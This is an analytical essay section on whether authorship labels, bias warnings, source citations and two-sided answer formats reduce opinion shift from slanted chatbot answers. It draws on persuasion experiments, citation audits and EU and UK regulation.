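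Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires several kinds of authorship label. Chatbot providers must design their products so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction, unless this is already obvious. Companies whose systems generate text must mark the output in a form that software can detect, unless the tool only assists with standard editing. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

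The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and set Article 50 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later deadline for the machine-readable marks of systems already on the market, but not for the notice that people are dealing with AI. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) notes that two similar bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 did not pass.

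These duties all concern where a text came from. Under Article 50, the liberal and conservative summaries of the Seattle strike would carry the same label, and so would a balanced one. A company can therefore comply while its chatbot's default answers lean in one direction. Article 50 may still help in other ways, such as by letting people recognise fabricated images or automated accounts, but the experiments on authorship labels give little reason to expect it to reduce opinion shift.

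### General warnings

Experiments on general warnings have produced conflicting results. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six views that the researchers classed as economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of these views with GPT-4.1 in a three-round conversation. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the consensus among academic economists as persuasively as it could without deception.

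The preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which one group read a general warning before talking with a chatbot. They read that AI systems may show bias despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". Among people who saw no notice, agreement with a misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 after the conversation. The estimated effect of the general warning was 0.026 points, or about 2% of that change.

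Warnings also failed in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 participants on software that suggests phrases as people write. In one experiment, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing, some with an assistant that suggested arguments in favour of the tests. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale.

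In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they started and told others about it right after they finished. Neither notice reduced the shift. Most people who saw the slanted suggestions thought they were reasonable and balanced.

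This failure may not carry over to people who only read an answer. The assistant influenced what participants wrote, and people often bring their opinions into line with what they have just written, which a warning doesn't undo. Participants who read the assistant's arguments as a plain list, without its help in writing, shifted less. But opinions also moved among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words, so writing those words cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from the warnings, because it divided 1,097 people among at least four groups.

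Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found the opposite. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, a chatbot tried to change people's views, usually by arguing against their initial position. One experiment used GPT-4.1 on housing policy, and the other used Grok 4.5 on 15 political questions. Some participants first read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that the models may present information selectively to emphasise one side.

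This general warning reduced opinion change by 45.9% (95% confidence interval 33.4% to 58.4%). That figure is pooled from two quite different experiments, and in the one with Grok the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. People who start with an extreme opinion also tend to give a more moderate answer the second time, whatever they read in between. This tendency probably explains some of the opinion change, and a warning would not prevent it. Orchinik and Rand's comparison between warned and unwarned people is still sound, because the warning was randomly assigned.

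The wording of the warnings could plausibly explain the conflict. Orchinik and Rand told participants that the model could have motives, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison told them about a flaw that designers were trying to fix. According to a long-standing theory in psychology, people resist influence when they recognise that someone intends to persuade them. A flaw in a tool gives them less reason to resist. But the experiments also differed in topics and questions, and nobody has yet tested the two wordings side by side.

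If wording is the explanation, it is hard to write a warning for default answers that is both accurate and effective. With latent bias, nobody has told the model to persuade anyone, so a warning about manipulation would mislead readers about the answer. An honest notice would explain that training can leave a slant the developer did not intend, but a similar warning had almost no effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

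### Noticing bias and knowing about AI

A general warning can help only if people who suspect bias are less influenced by it. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that suspecting bias does not reduce its influence. In the study, 299 Democrats and Republicans talked with a version of GPT-3.5 that was liberal, conservative or neutral. They discussed unfamiliar political topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), and divided a city's budget between four services.

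The slanted models moved people toward the models' own bias, including many people from the opposite party. In the budget task, the liberal and conservative models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but framed the choice differently. The conservative model, for instance, put more weight on safety and on what the city owed its veterans.

Fisher and colleagues found that about 54% of the people who talked with a slanted model recognised its bias, but were influenced about as much as those who didn't. The sample was small, and the study measured recognition after the conversation rather than assigning it at random. Stronger bias may also have been easier to recognise, which could hide a real benefit of noticing it. The finding still makes sense for framing, because a voter who realises that a chatbot is stressing public safety doesn't know what it would have told her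 about schools.

Knowing more about AI in general showed slightly more promise. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less influenced on topics that conservatives usually support, and two of the budget results pointed weakly in the same direction. Fisher and colleagues recommend AI education on this basis, but they describe the evidence only as a source of hypotheses. People who say they know more about AI may also be better educated or more confident in their opinions, and either could explain the difference.

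Orchinik and Rand present their warning as a short lesson in AI literacy, and their results are the best experimental evidence that such lessons can work. But the content of the lesson matters. Before showing the article on basic income, Wang and colleagues gave half of their participants a neutral explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. The authorship label then lowered perceived accuracy much less than among people who had read no explanation. The researchers suggest that the explanation made AI writing seem more normal. Teaching people what AI can do may therefore make them less wary of its answers, and they may become more wary if they learn how it can select and emphasise facts.

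Teaching people about AI errors would be less useful when the answers are accurate. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that stressing an AI system's risk of error, instead of its accuracy, made people less likely to follow its incorrect recommendations in a medical task. But a slanted answer that is accurate would pass a fact-check, and someone who has learned to check facts might then trust it more than before.

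### Directional warnings

Participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's two remaining groups read directional warnings, which always described the model as leaning towards the other party. Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of left-leaning material, which could make its answers favour progressive views, and Democrats read the equivalent about right-leaning material. One of the two groups also read about political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the other party.

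| Notice before the conversation | Change in agreement with the misconception | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | |
| General warning | −1.17 | 2% |
| Directional warning | −0.93 | 23% |
| Directional warning with details about Altman | −0.86 | 28% |

Both directional warnings worked better than the general one. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap (9% to 35% and 16% to 40%), so the experiment doesn't show that the details about Altman added anything. The shorter warning is the best available model for an honest notice about latent bias because it described the slant as an accidental result of training and did not accuse anyone of manipulation.

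But the warnings did not help people detect a real slant. Democrats and Republicans talked with the same model, with the same instructions, after reading opposite claims about its politics. Both groups resisted it more, and the difference between them was not significant. People seem to have reacted to the idea of a hostile source, so a directional warning could reduce persuasion even if the company had the direction wrong. In the conversations, those who saw the details about Altman wrote more and argued more, but were no more dismissive.

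The details about Altman also show how easily a warning can itself be slanted. To avoid deceiving anyone, DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements and authentic photographs. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect President Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to President Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Like a slanted answer, these selections of accurate facts gave each party a different impression of the same man.

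A public notice would also reach people whose own side the model favours. If a chatbot's answers on labour history lean liberal, a notice about this might make conservatives more resistant but have no effect on liberals, or even reassure them. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test this, because they named only the opposing party in their directional warnings. Since the liberal version of the historical summaries moved liberals and moderates as well as conservatives, a notice that protected only conservatives would not prevent much of the shift and could widen the gap between the parties.

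Warning people which way a chatbot will push them has not always worked measurably better than a general warning. In their experiment with Grok, Orchinik and Rand told one group which answer the chatbot would try to make them agree or disagree with. This reduced opinion change by 3.50 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.23 for the general warning alone, a difference that was far from significant. The general warning may already have made people suspicious enough, or people may care less about the direction of an argument than about whether it comes from the other party.

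### The cost to accurate answers

The directional warnings that reduced persuasion did so by making it harder for the model to correct misconceptions. Among people who strongly agreed with a misconception at the start, 34.4% of those who saw no notice abandoned it after the conversation, compared with 22.1% of those who had read the warning with details about Altman. Most academic economists reject the six beliefs tested. Some of them, such as the comparison between government and household budgets, involve judgement as well as fact, but they are close enough to ordinary errors that the lower correction rate is a real drawback of the warnings.

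The same warning lowered people's general trust in chatbots (d = −0.10) and their willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions (d = −0.20). The warning gave them no way to tell a slanted answer from a sound one, so the lost trust would apply to both. A small loss might still be healthy if people had trusted chatbots too much.

Orchinik and Rand's warning looks better on this measure, since it didn't significantly reduce trust in AI. Trust fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, and the confidence interval rules out a drop of more than about 2.4 points. However, stable trust doesn't prove that people would still learn from accurate answers. Orchinik and Rand always had the chatbot argue a side, and they leave for future research whether their warning would also weaken useful persuasion. In Wang and colleagues' study, even labeling an article as AI-written led participants to judge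 it less accurate.

### From persuasive text to default answers

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told a model to persuade people or to favour one side, so we can only infer whether the results apply to factual answers that nobody asked the model to slant. The inference is fairly safe for authorship labels. If people don't discount an openly argumentative message after learning that AI wrote it, they are unlikely to discount a summary that reads like an encyclopedia entry.

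It is risky to assume that a warning that works for a chatbot that argues against the reader's views will also work for default answers. When a chatbot argues with her, the reader can see what the warning was about. A default answer about the Seattle strike doesn't make that clear. She might forget the warning because the text seems neutral, or become suspicious of sentences that have no slant.

The size of a warning's effect is just as hard to apply to default summaries. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%, or 0.22 standard deviations of opinion. If warnings remove a fixed share of any shift, the same warning would reduce the default summaries' liberal shift from d = 0.14 to about 0.10. If warnings instead push opinion away from the source by a fixed amount, it would turn that liberal shift into a conservative shift of about 0.08. The experiment does not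 show which is correct, because every participant talked with a model that was trying hard to persuade them.

The four-group design described earlier could settle the question, but the trial would have to be very large. Just comparing the default summary with and without the warning would require about 10,200 readers per group to detect a 28% reduction in a shift of d = 0.14.

The participants in these experiments also saw their notice only once, around the time of a single task. If a chatbot company showed a warning with every answer, users might soon stop reading it. To show warnings only with answers likely to be slanted, the company would first have to identify them.

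## Source citations

Source citations let a reader who doubts a claim, such as one about the Seattle strike, follow a link and see whether the cited web page supports it. The company can attach links to every answer without first working out which answers are slanted. But citations can only confirm what an answer includes, and they don't show which facts from the cited page the answer omits or which other pages would have given a different account.

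### How sources enter an answer

A chatbot with web search typically produces a cited answer by retrieving pages that match the question, selecting some for the model to read, having the model summarise them, and attaching links to the sentences. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) places Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many of its results pages, closer to this approach than to chatbot answers written from a model's memory alone.

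Retrieval depends on how people word their questions and on what others have published. A search for "Seattle strike solidarity" will probably find different pages from a search for "Seattle strike disruption". If unions have written more about the strike than employers have, even a neutrally worded question will bring up mostly union accounts.

The system then chooses among the retrieved pages, and a rule unrelated to politics can still favour one side. For example, selecting pages that answer the question in their first paragraph will favour whichever side's writers do that more often. A balanced selection doesn't guarantee a balanced summary. The search summaries that Xu and colleagues tested emphasised only benefits or only harms, although the twelve results beneath them were evenly divided.

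Links can also mislead readers about where an answer came from. In an experiment on trust, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025) had ChatGPT answer a question, then searched Google for pages relevant to the answer and attached the top results. A search like this will tend to find pages that agree with the answer. Even when the model did use the linked page, the link supports one sentence, not the emphasis of the whole answer. For example, an answer can correctly cite an encyclopedia entry for the number of strikers even if the entry is mostly about why the strike failed.

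### Correct citations, one-sided sources

Suppose a search for the Seattle strike returns twelve pages. Five come from unions and labour-history groups, four from encyclopedias and universities, and three from newspapers and business groups that stress the disruption. The chatbot writes four sentences and cites four of the labour pages.

| Sentence in the answer | Cited page |
|---|---|
| Some 65,000 Seattle workers stopped work in February 1919. | A union's anniversary page |
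| It began in support of shipyard workers who were striking for higher pay. | A labour museum |
| Members of many unions took part in solidarity. | A labour-history society |
| The strike lasted from 6 to 11 February. | A magazine for union members |

Each page supports the sentence that cites it, so the answer would get a perfect score in an audit of citation accuracy. A reader who opened all four links would confirm every sentence, and her view might become even more slanted in the same direction. She wouldn't learn from the answer that the strike failed or that it brought the city to a halt, and she would have no reason to suspect that the search had also found three pages about the disruption.

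The chatbot could make its source list look balanced without changing a word of a slanted answer. It could cite a business group for the number of strikers and a newspaper for the dates, since they would give the same figures. Anyone auditing citations for slant therefore has to compare the answer with the pages available, as well as check each link.

### Which sources chatbots choose

Chatbots' answers to news questions can have lopsided source lists. For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT cited the left-leaning Guardian in 58% of its answers, but the right-leaning Telegraph in only 4% and the Daily Mail in none. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, while Google's AI Overviews cited it for 52.5% of the queries that produced an overview, though there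 were only 61 of these. A tool that cites a left-leaning newspaper doesn't necessarily write a left-leaning answer.

IPPR attributes some of these differences to business arrangements. The Guardian has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to block AI companies from using its content. Retraining the model to be more even-handed wouldn't remove a lean that comes from contracts and access.

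Publishers could have a similar effect on Google's summaries by withholding their content. According to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), any website has been able to opt out of Google's AI search features since 31 August 2026 without affecting its position in ordinary results. If more publishers on one side of politics opt out than on the other, the remaining sources will lean the other way, even if Google changes nothing.

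Researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology examined more than 14,000 search results. They told NJIT's news service that reliable publishers that opt out of training Google's Gemini models tend to appear less often in AI Overviews, or not at all, though they don't know why. They also found almost no overlap between the sources in the overviews and those in the ordinary results for the same query, so someone who follows only the overview's links will see very different sources.

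In the most detailed recent audit, *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) submitted 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots with web search. They retrieved readable text from about 73% of the 26,266 pages the chatbots cited, and a detection tool classified about 16% of those readable pages as AI-generated.

| Chatbot | Sources cited per answer | AI-generated share |
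|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% |

The true share may be higher, because the detector missed about 31% of the 105 articles Allaham and Diakopoulos tested it on, all from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. An AI-generated page may still be accurate and fair, but it is a poor check on a chatbot's framing. If the model that wrote the page has the same latent bias as the model that summarises it, the citation will look like independent support when it isn't.

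Google's AI Overviews may favour AI-generated pages as sources. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* found that they cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones with the same search ranking. The difference came mainly from citations to pages that the search had not retrieved.

The chatbots in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit cited a few sites repeatedly and thousands of others only once or twice. The 25 most-cited sites accounted for 23.8% of all citations. Government sites received a third of that group's citations and Wikipedia received 15.2%, or about 3.6% of the total. News organisations barely featured in the top 25. Wikipedia's prominence makes it harder to use as a baseline text, because a chatbot that summarises a Wikipedia article may reproduce any slant it has, and comparing the two would then not reveal that slant.

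Users can't easily correct a chatbot's choice of sources by asking for citations. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Overviews on mental health questions, found that explicit requests for sources changed the citations only modestly.

### Whether the pages support the claims

Citations are often less accurate than those in the Seattle example. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford University audited four search engines that generate answers and found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the statements that seemed most fluent and useful were the least likely to be supported. Sentences pieced together from the cited pages read awkwardly but were usually well supported, so readers who checked only the awkward sentences would have missed the ones most likely to lack support.

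A whole answer is much more likely than a single sentence to lack full support from its cited sources, because one unsupported claim is enough. *The Citation Accuracy Crisis*, from Everything PR News, describes a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* in which 50 to 90% of models' responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

Sometimes the link itself is wrong. Altiorem's *AI search has a citation problem* summarises a test in which researchers gave AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools often invented links, or cited a copy on another site instead of the original article. Identifying an article from an excerpt is an unusual task, though, and newer models may do better on all of these tests.

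### How often people follow the links

Few people open the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. They clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

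The 1% figure is approximate. Pew Research Center reran each search in April to see what the page contained and recorded at most three links from each summary, so it could have missed some clicks. It also counted clicks on links that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results as summary clicks, which would raise the figure. PPC Land reported that Google dismissed the study and called its sample of searches unrepresentative. But *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which also uses a panel's browsing data, gives the same rate of about 1%. It found that AI Overviews were associated with fewer clicks even after accounting for differences between people and between the kinds of query that trigger an overview.

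*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides firmer evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks and randomly assigned them to see Google as usual, to have AI Overviews hidden, or to use Google's conversational AI Mode. For queries that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for those whose extension hid it. They were also 33% more likely to click nothing.

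Hiding the overviews didn't make people less satisfied with their searches, and most of them didn't notice the change. Removing a summary may therefore do more to get people to read the sources than adding links to the summary would. The overviews reduced clicks mainly in searches where they appeared at the very top, so moving them further down might also help. But Agarwal and Sen didn't measure opinions, and the ordinary results that people clicked instead could be slanted too.

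People rarely open a chatbot's sources, even when they have a reason to check them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) reports an experiment in which 394 Americans used a chatbot to research a short essay on a controversial subject, such as universal health care. The researchers asked them to use credible and accurate information, but most never opened a source. The layout with the most clicks, a list that people had to expand, averaged 0.85 clicks per person over a conversation of nearly five prompts.

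If 1% of readers follow a link, and doing so removes their whole opinion shift, the average shift falls by 1%. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, this would reduce the default text's shift from 0.10 points to 0.099. Citations can have a larger effect only if they influence people who don't click, or if they change how the company writes its answers.

### Trust and opinion shift

Citations influence people who don't click them, mainly by raising their trust in the answer. Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how far they trusted each answer. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw links taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

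Participants in Ding and colleagues' study hovered over at least one link to check its web address in only 9.8% of the answers that had links. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less. This doesn't show that checking lowers trust, since people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. A larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), also found that links and citations raised trust when they were incorrect or invented.

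Evidence conflicts on whether people who trust AI more are easier to influence, so higher trust does not necessarily mean a larger opinion shift. Measuring the shift directly requires showing people the same answer with and without its sources. He and Liu came close to this design by comparing a chatbot that showed no sources with four source layouts: the expandable list, cards that appeared when people pointed at a citation, a list below the answer, and a sidebar that lined up each source with the sentence it supported. All five versions searched the web, but each participant had a separate conversation, so the answers differed.

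Only the sidebar significantly increased agreement with the proposition that participants had researched. This would be worrying for a safeguard, but the evidence is weak. With about 79 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around d = 0.45 or larger, more than three times the shift from GPT-4o's default summaries. The researchers also tested many outcomes and reported no correction for false positives. Their statistical model let the sidebar's effect vary with the number of citations, so unless they adjusted for the average number, the significant result applies to a sidebar with no citations. By their estimates, the effect would shrink to zero at roughly 30 citations, although the shrinkage was not significant.

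Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 for the use of explicit sources, evidence and numbers. Each extra point was associated with 0.007 points more opinion change on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.013 to 0.026), which is indistinguishable from zero. They studied deliberate persuasion and did not randomly assign how much evidence the chatbot used. If models used more evidence when people resisted, for example, that could have hidden a real effect.

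A randomised part of the same study supports the finding. Chen and colleagues instructed some of the chatbots to persuade with information and gave others no advice on how to persuade. The instruction did not make the chatbots more persuasive overall, though it helped Claude and Grok and made GPT-5 considerably less persuasive. Neither result shows the effect of citations alone, because the instruction and the ratings both covered facts and figures as well as sources.

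These studies give no good reason to expect ordinary citations to reduce opinion shift. A trial comparing default answers with and without links could still detect a modest effect, but it would need thousands of readers per group.

### Stronger citation designs

Designers could make citations reveal more about selection, for example by showing the range of pages the system considered. In the Seattle example, the system could add a line below the answer saying that the search found twelve pages, the answer used four from labour groups, and three unused pages stressed disruption. Readers would see the omission without clicking anything. But someone would have to classify the pages, and the line would not help if the search had missed the employers' accounts. It would also have to cover cited pages that the search never retrieved, like those in the audit of AI Overviews.

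Citations could also describe each source's type and owner, such as "magazine published by a trade union". This would help readers who don't recognise a site's name, and it would make four labour sources in a row easy to notice. But it could also act like a directional warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants resisted accurate arguments when they thought the source favoured the other party, so a conservative might dismiss a correct figure on strikes because a union had published it. Labelling AI-generated pages would be even harder, because detectors miss many of them.

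Companies can also limit which pages a chatbot can use. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, is launching a chatbot that draws only on sources the company considers reliable, according to Pew Research Center. This should reduce errors, but reliable sources can still lean one way as a group, as the news outlets Wikipedia cites seem to.

Quoting sources that disagree is more promising because it changes the answer itself. If the Seattle answer quoted a striker and a shopkeeper, even readers who ignored the links would read both accounts. The model would still choose the quotations, and it could pair one side's best argument with the other's worst. It would also need a rule, set by balance standards, for how much space each side deserves.

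IPPR proposes standardised "nutrition labels" for AI news answers. Press Gazette reports that these would tell users how a tool selects its sources, and that IPPR also wants users to have more active choice over their answers. A label might contain figures like IPPR's own, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that use each newspaper. A standard format would let people compare chatbots, and publishing the figures could embarrass a company into broadening its sources, even if few users read them.

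However, a label for a whole product gives users little information about any one answer, and percentages would mean little for a single answer with four sources. IPPR (2026) warns that the way AI tools choose sources can change overnight, so labels could also go out of date quickly. Giving users more choice has a drawback too, because someone who selects only newspapers she agrees with would replace latent bias with prompted bias, although she would at least know which way the answer leaned.

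The experiments on citations tested none of these designs, so the designs' effect on opinion is unknown. Quoting opposing sources and summarising the unused pages are the most promising, because they don't depend on readers following links.

### Attribution rules for Google in the UK

On 3 June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed rules on how Google credits the sources in its AI summaries. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, and to give users a clear way to reach it. The duty covers summaries shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. The CMA gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, plus three more months to let publishers withhold individual pages, according to its summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

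The rules mainly protect publishers and don't require a balanced choice of sources. Google must consider "source diversity" when it attributes content, but the same clause also lists user experience and "design aesthetics". An overview that clearly and accurately credited four labour groups for its account of the Seattle strike could probably comply.

An earlier draft of the CMA's guidance referred to crediting content that made a "significant contribution" to a response. Google objected that this was hard to determine and could force it to display dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA accepted that the test was ambiguous and technically difficult, and dropped it. A rule requiring companies to list every page they considered would probably meet the same objection.

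The transparency duties may be more useful for detecting slant. Google has to explain how it selects content for attribution, how it monitors accuracy, and how publishers can report missing or incorrect credits. A general explanation could help outside researchers design better audits, though it won't show which pages Google left out of a particular summary. Google must also give publishers figures on how often people see and click their content in its AI features. If enough publishers shared those figures, researchers could check Pew's 1% estimate without relying on a browsing panel.

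## Answer formats that show more than one framing

Readers can ignore a warning or a link more easily than the wording of the answer, so designers can try to reduce opinion shift by changing what the answer contains or where it appears on the page.

Take an invented state that raised its minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour. Someone asks a chatbot whether the rise cost jobs, and gets this answer:

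> In the year after the rise, restaurants in the state added jobs at only a third the rate of those in neighbouring states, 1% compared with 3%. Many owners said higher wages had made them put off hiring.

Both sentences are accurate, and most readers would probably conclude that the rise led to job losses. But the answer leaves out two facts that someone defending the rise would start with: the state's restaurants were already growing more slowly than those in neighbouring states before the rise, and a large factory closed in the state soon after it.

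### When people meet opposing framings

Early framing experiments usually showed each participant a single framing. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that people hear both sides in a real political debate. They asked Americans about government spending on the poor and whether an extremist group should be free to hold a rally. Some people heard a version of the rally question that stressed free speech, some heard one that stressed the risk of violence, and some heard both. A single framing moved opinions towards it, but people who heard both mostly took the side that fitted their existing values.

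Showing two framings has an advantage over a general warning because the reader doesn't have to detect a slant or guess its size. The answer supplies the considerations that a one-sided text would have left out. But the reader still needs relevant values to weigh them. Settled views on free speech can help her judge a rally, but if she has never thought about wage floors, she may have little to guide her. The protection may therefore be weakest on unfamiliar subjects, where default answers seem most likely to shift opinions.

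Whether opposing framings cancel out depends on how strong each one is, as Chong and Druckman (2007) showed in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*. They first had people rate how effective various arguments were, then gave other participants different combinations of strong and weak ones. On one topic, a proposal to limit urban growth, the strong arguments were that limits would preserve open space and that they would have economic costs. A weak one was that the issue was too complicated for voters to decide. Two strong opposing arguments roughly cancelled out, but a strong argument outweighed a weak one, and the weak one sometimes backfired. Repeating a weak argument added little.

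Giving each side equal space is therefore not enough. If one paragraph about the minimum wage quotes a worried café owner and the other discusses growth rates, readers may find the café owner more persuasive even if the paragraphs are the same length. A company could have readers rate each paragraph's strength in advance, as Chong and Druckman did, but those ratings measure how persuasive people find an argument, which can differ from how well the evidence supports it. Making both sides equally persuasive might mean making a weak argument seem stronger than it is, and balance standards have to specify when that is acceptable.

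The two framings should also appear in the same answer. In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) found that opposing messages neutralised each other when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A reader who sees one framing today and asks for the other next month would probably end up closer to the second.

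### Competing framings side by side

The simplest format gives each side a paragraph. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 20 divisive American policy issues, including the minimum wage. The researchers adapted questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some politically charged. GPT-5.4 answered each one with a short paragraph from each side's perspective and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The researchers also collected default answers from five models and one-sided answers from GPT-5.4. Each of 7,434 Americans rated four answers without knowing which model had written them.

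| GPT-5.4's answer | Approval on the conservative side (0 to 1) | Approval on the liberal side (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Both perspectives | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Conservative perspective only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal perspective only | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Compared with the default, the two-sided answer raised approval among conservatives much more than it lowered it among liberals. Both groups liked it only slightly less than an answer that took their own side. The drop was larger on some issues. When the answer included the other side as well as their own, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion and liberals' fell by 14% on police funding. One participant who read a two-sided answer about school vouchers complained that "there are not two sides of this coin". People praised the two-sided answers less often than the defaults for being clear and concise. But only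 4% of the ratings of two-sided answers were strongly negative, compared with 7% for the defaults.

People can approve of an answer that shifts their opinion, so approval doesn't show whether a shift occurred. In Velez and colleagues' preliminary experiment, a chatbot that presented social media favourably left people with more positive attitudes towards it than one that weighed its pros and cons. This result comes closer to measuring the effect on opinion, but it doesn't show how much the two-sided conversations changed people's opinions by themselves.

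Stray and colleagues also chose questions about what the government should do, where the two sides differ in their values. Whether a wage rise eliminated jobs is instead a factual question, and one side may have better evidence.

### Separating facts from interpretation

For a factual question, an answer can state the agreed facts once and then explain how people interpret them. In the minimum-wage example, it might look like this:

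| Part of the answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Agreed facts | The minimum wage rose from $12 to $15. Over the next year, restaurant jobs grew by 1% in the state and 3% in neighbouring states. In each of the three years before, they had grown by 2% in the state and 3% in neighbouring states. A large factory in the state closed soon after the rise. |
| First interpretation | The rise cost jobs. Growth halved in the state but held steady next door, and many owners said that higher wages had made them put off hiring. |
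| Second interpretation | The rise cost few jobs, if any. The state's restaurants were already growing more slowly than their neighbours, and the factory's closure cost them customers. |
| What would help decide | Growth in towns far from the factory. If restaurants slowed there too, the closure can't explain it. |

Restaurants in the state trailed their neighbours by two percentage points after the wage rise, but the earlier growth figures show that they already trailed by one point before it. A reader of the original answer could easily have blamed the wage rise for the whole gap. The last row also helps, because she can see from it what evidence to look for instead of being left to pick a side.

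Someone still has to choose the agreed facts. This list covers only restaurants and omits what happened to workers' pay. A reader who sees the minimum wage mainly as a way to reduce poverty might consider pay the most important fact, even though the question was about jobs. Separating the facts lets readers check both interpretations against the same list, but it doesn't remove the need to choose what goes on it.

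The format can also make an issue look more disputed than it is. Suppose the factory had stayed open and restaurants in the state had previously grown as fast as their neighbours. Almost no evidence would then support the second interpretation, but a template with two slots would still lead the model to fill both. A better template would let the number of interpretations vary and include a sentence on how well the evidence supports each one.

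### Rewriting loaded terms

A company could instead keep a single account and make its language more neutral, for instance by changing "job-killing wage hike" to "minimum-wage increase". Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, found that this kind of rewording had no detectable effect on readers. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to soften ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, then showed 176 Republicans a mix of originals and softened versions. The Republicans found the softened headlines no less biased and no more trustworthy, and were no more open to the views in them.

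One swap also made a headline less accurate by changing Trump's "new attack on the Civil Rights Act" to his "new criticism" of it. The article was about an executive order, which is more than criticism.

In a second experiment, with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, Feroz and Kunst let the model rephrase whole sentences. The new wording presented the headline's accusation as a belief, with phrases such as "viewed as permitting discrimination". Trust in the headlines rose by 0.37 points among conservatives and 0.16 among liberals on a seven-point scale, and readers became slightly more open to the articles' perspectives. But Feroz and Kunst had asked for "a conservative communication style", so this was closer to tailoring the text for an audience than to making it neutral. When other conservatives compared the originals with the rewrites, they thought a factual claim had changed in 38%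 of their judgements, compared with 24% for the word swaps.

Feroz and Kunst didn't measure opinions on the issues themselves. If readers trust a rewritten answer more but it still omits the same facts, the rewrite could increase opinion shift. The experiments also give another reason to be careful with simulated readers, because all six models that simulated the participants wrongly predicted that the word swaps would work. A company that tested only on those models would have adopted an ineffective safeguard.

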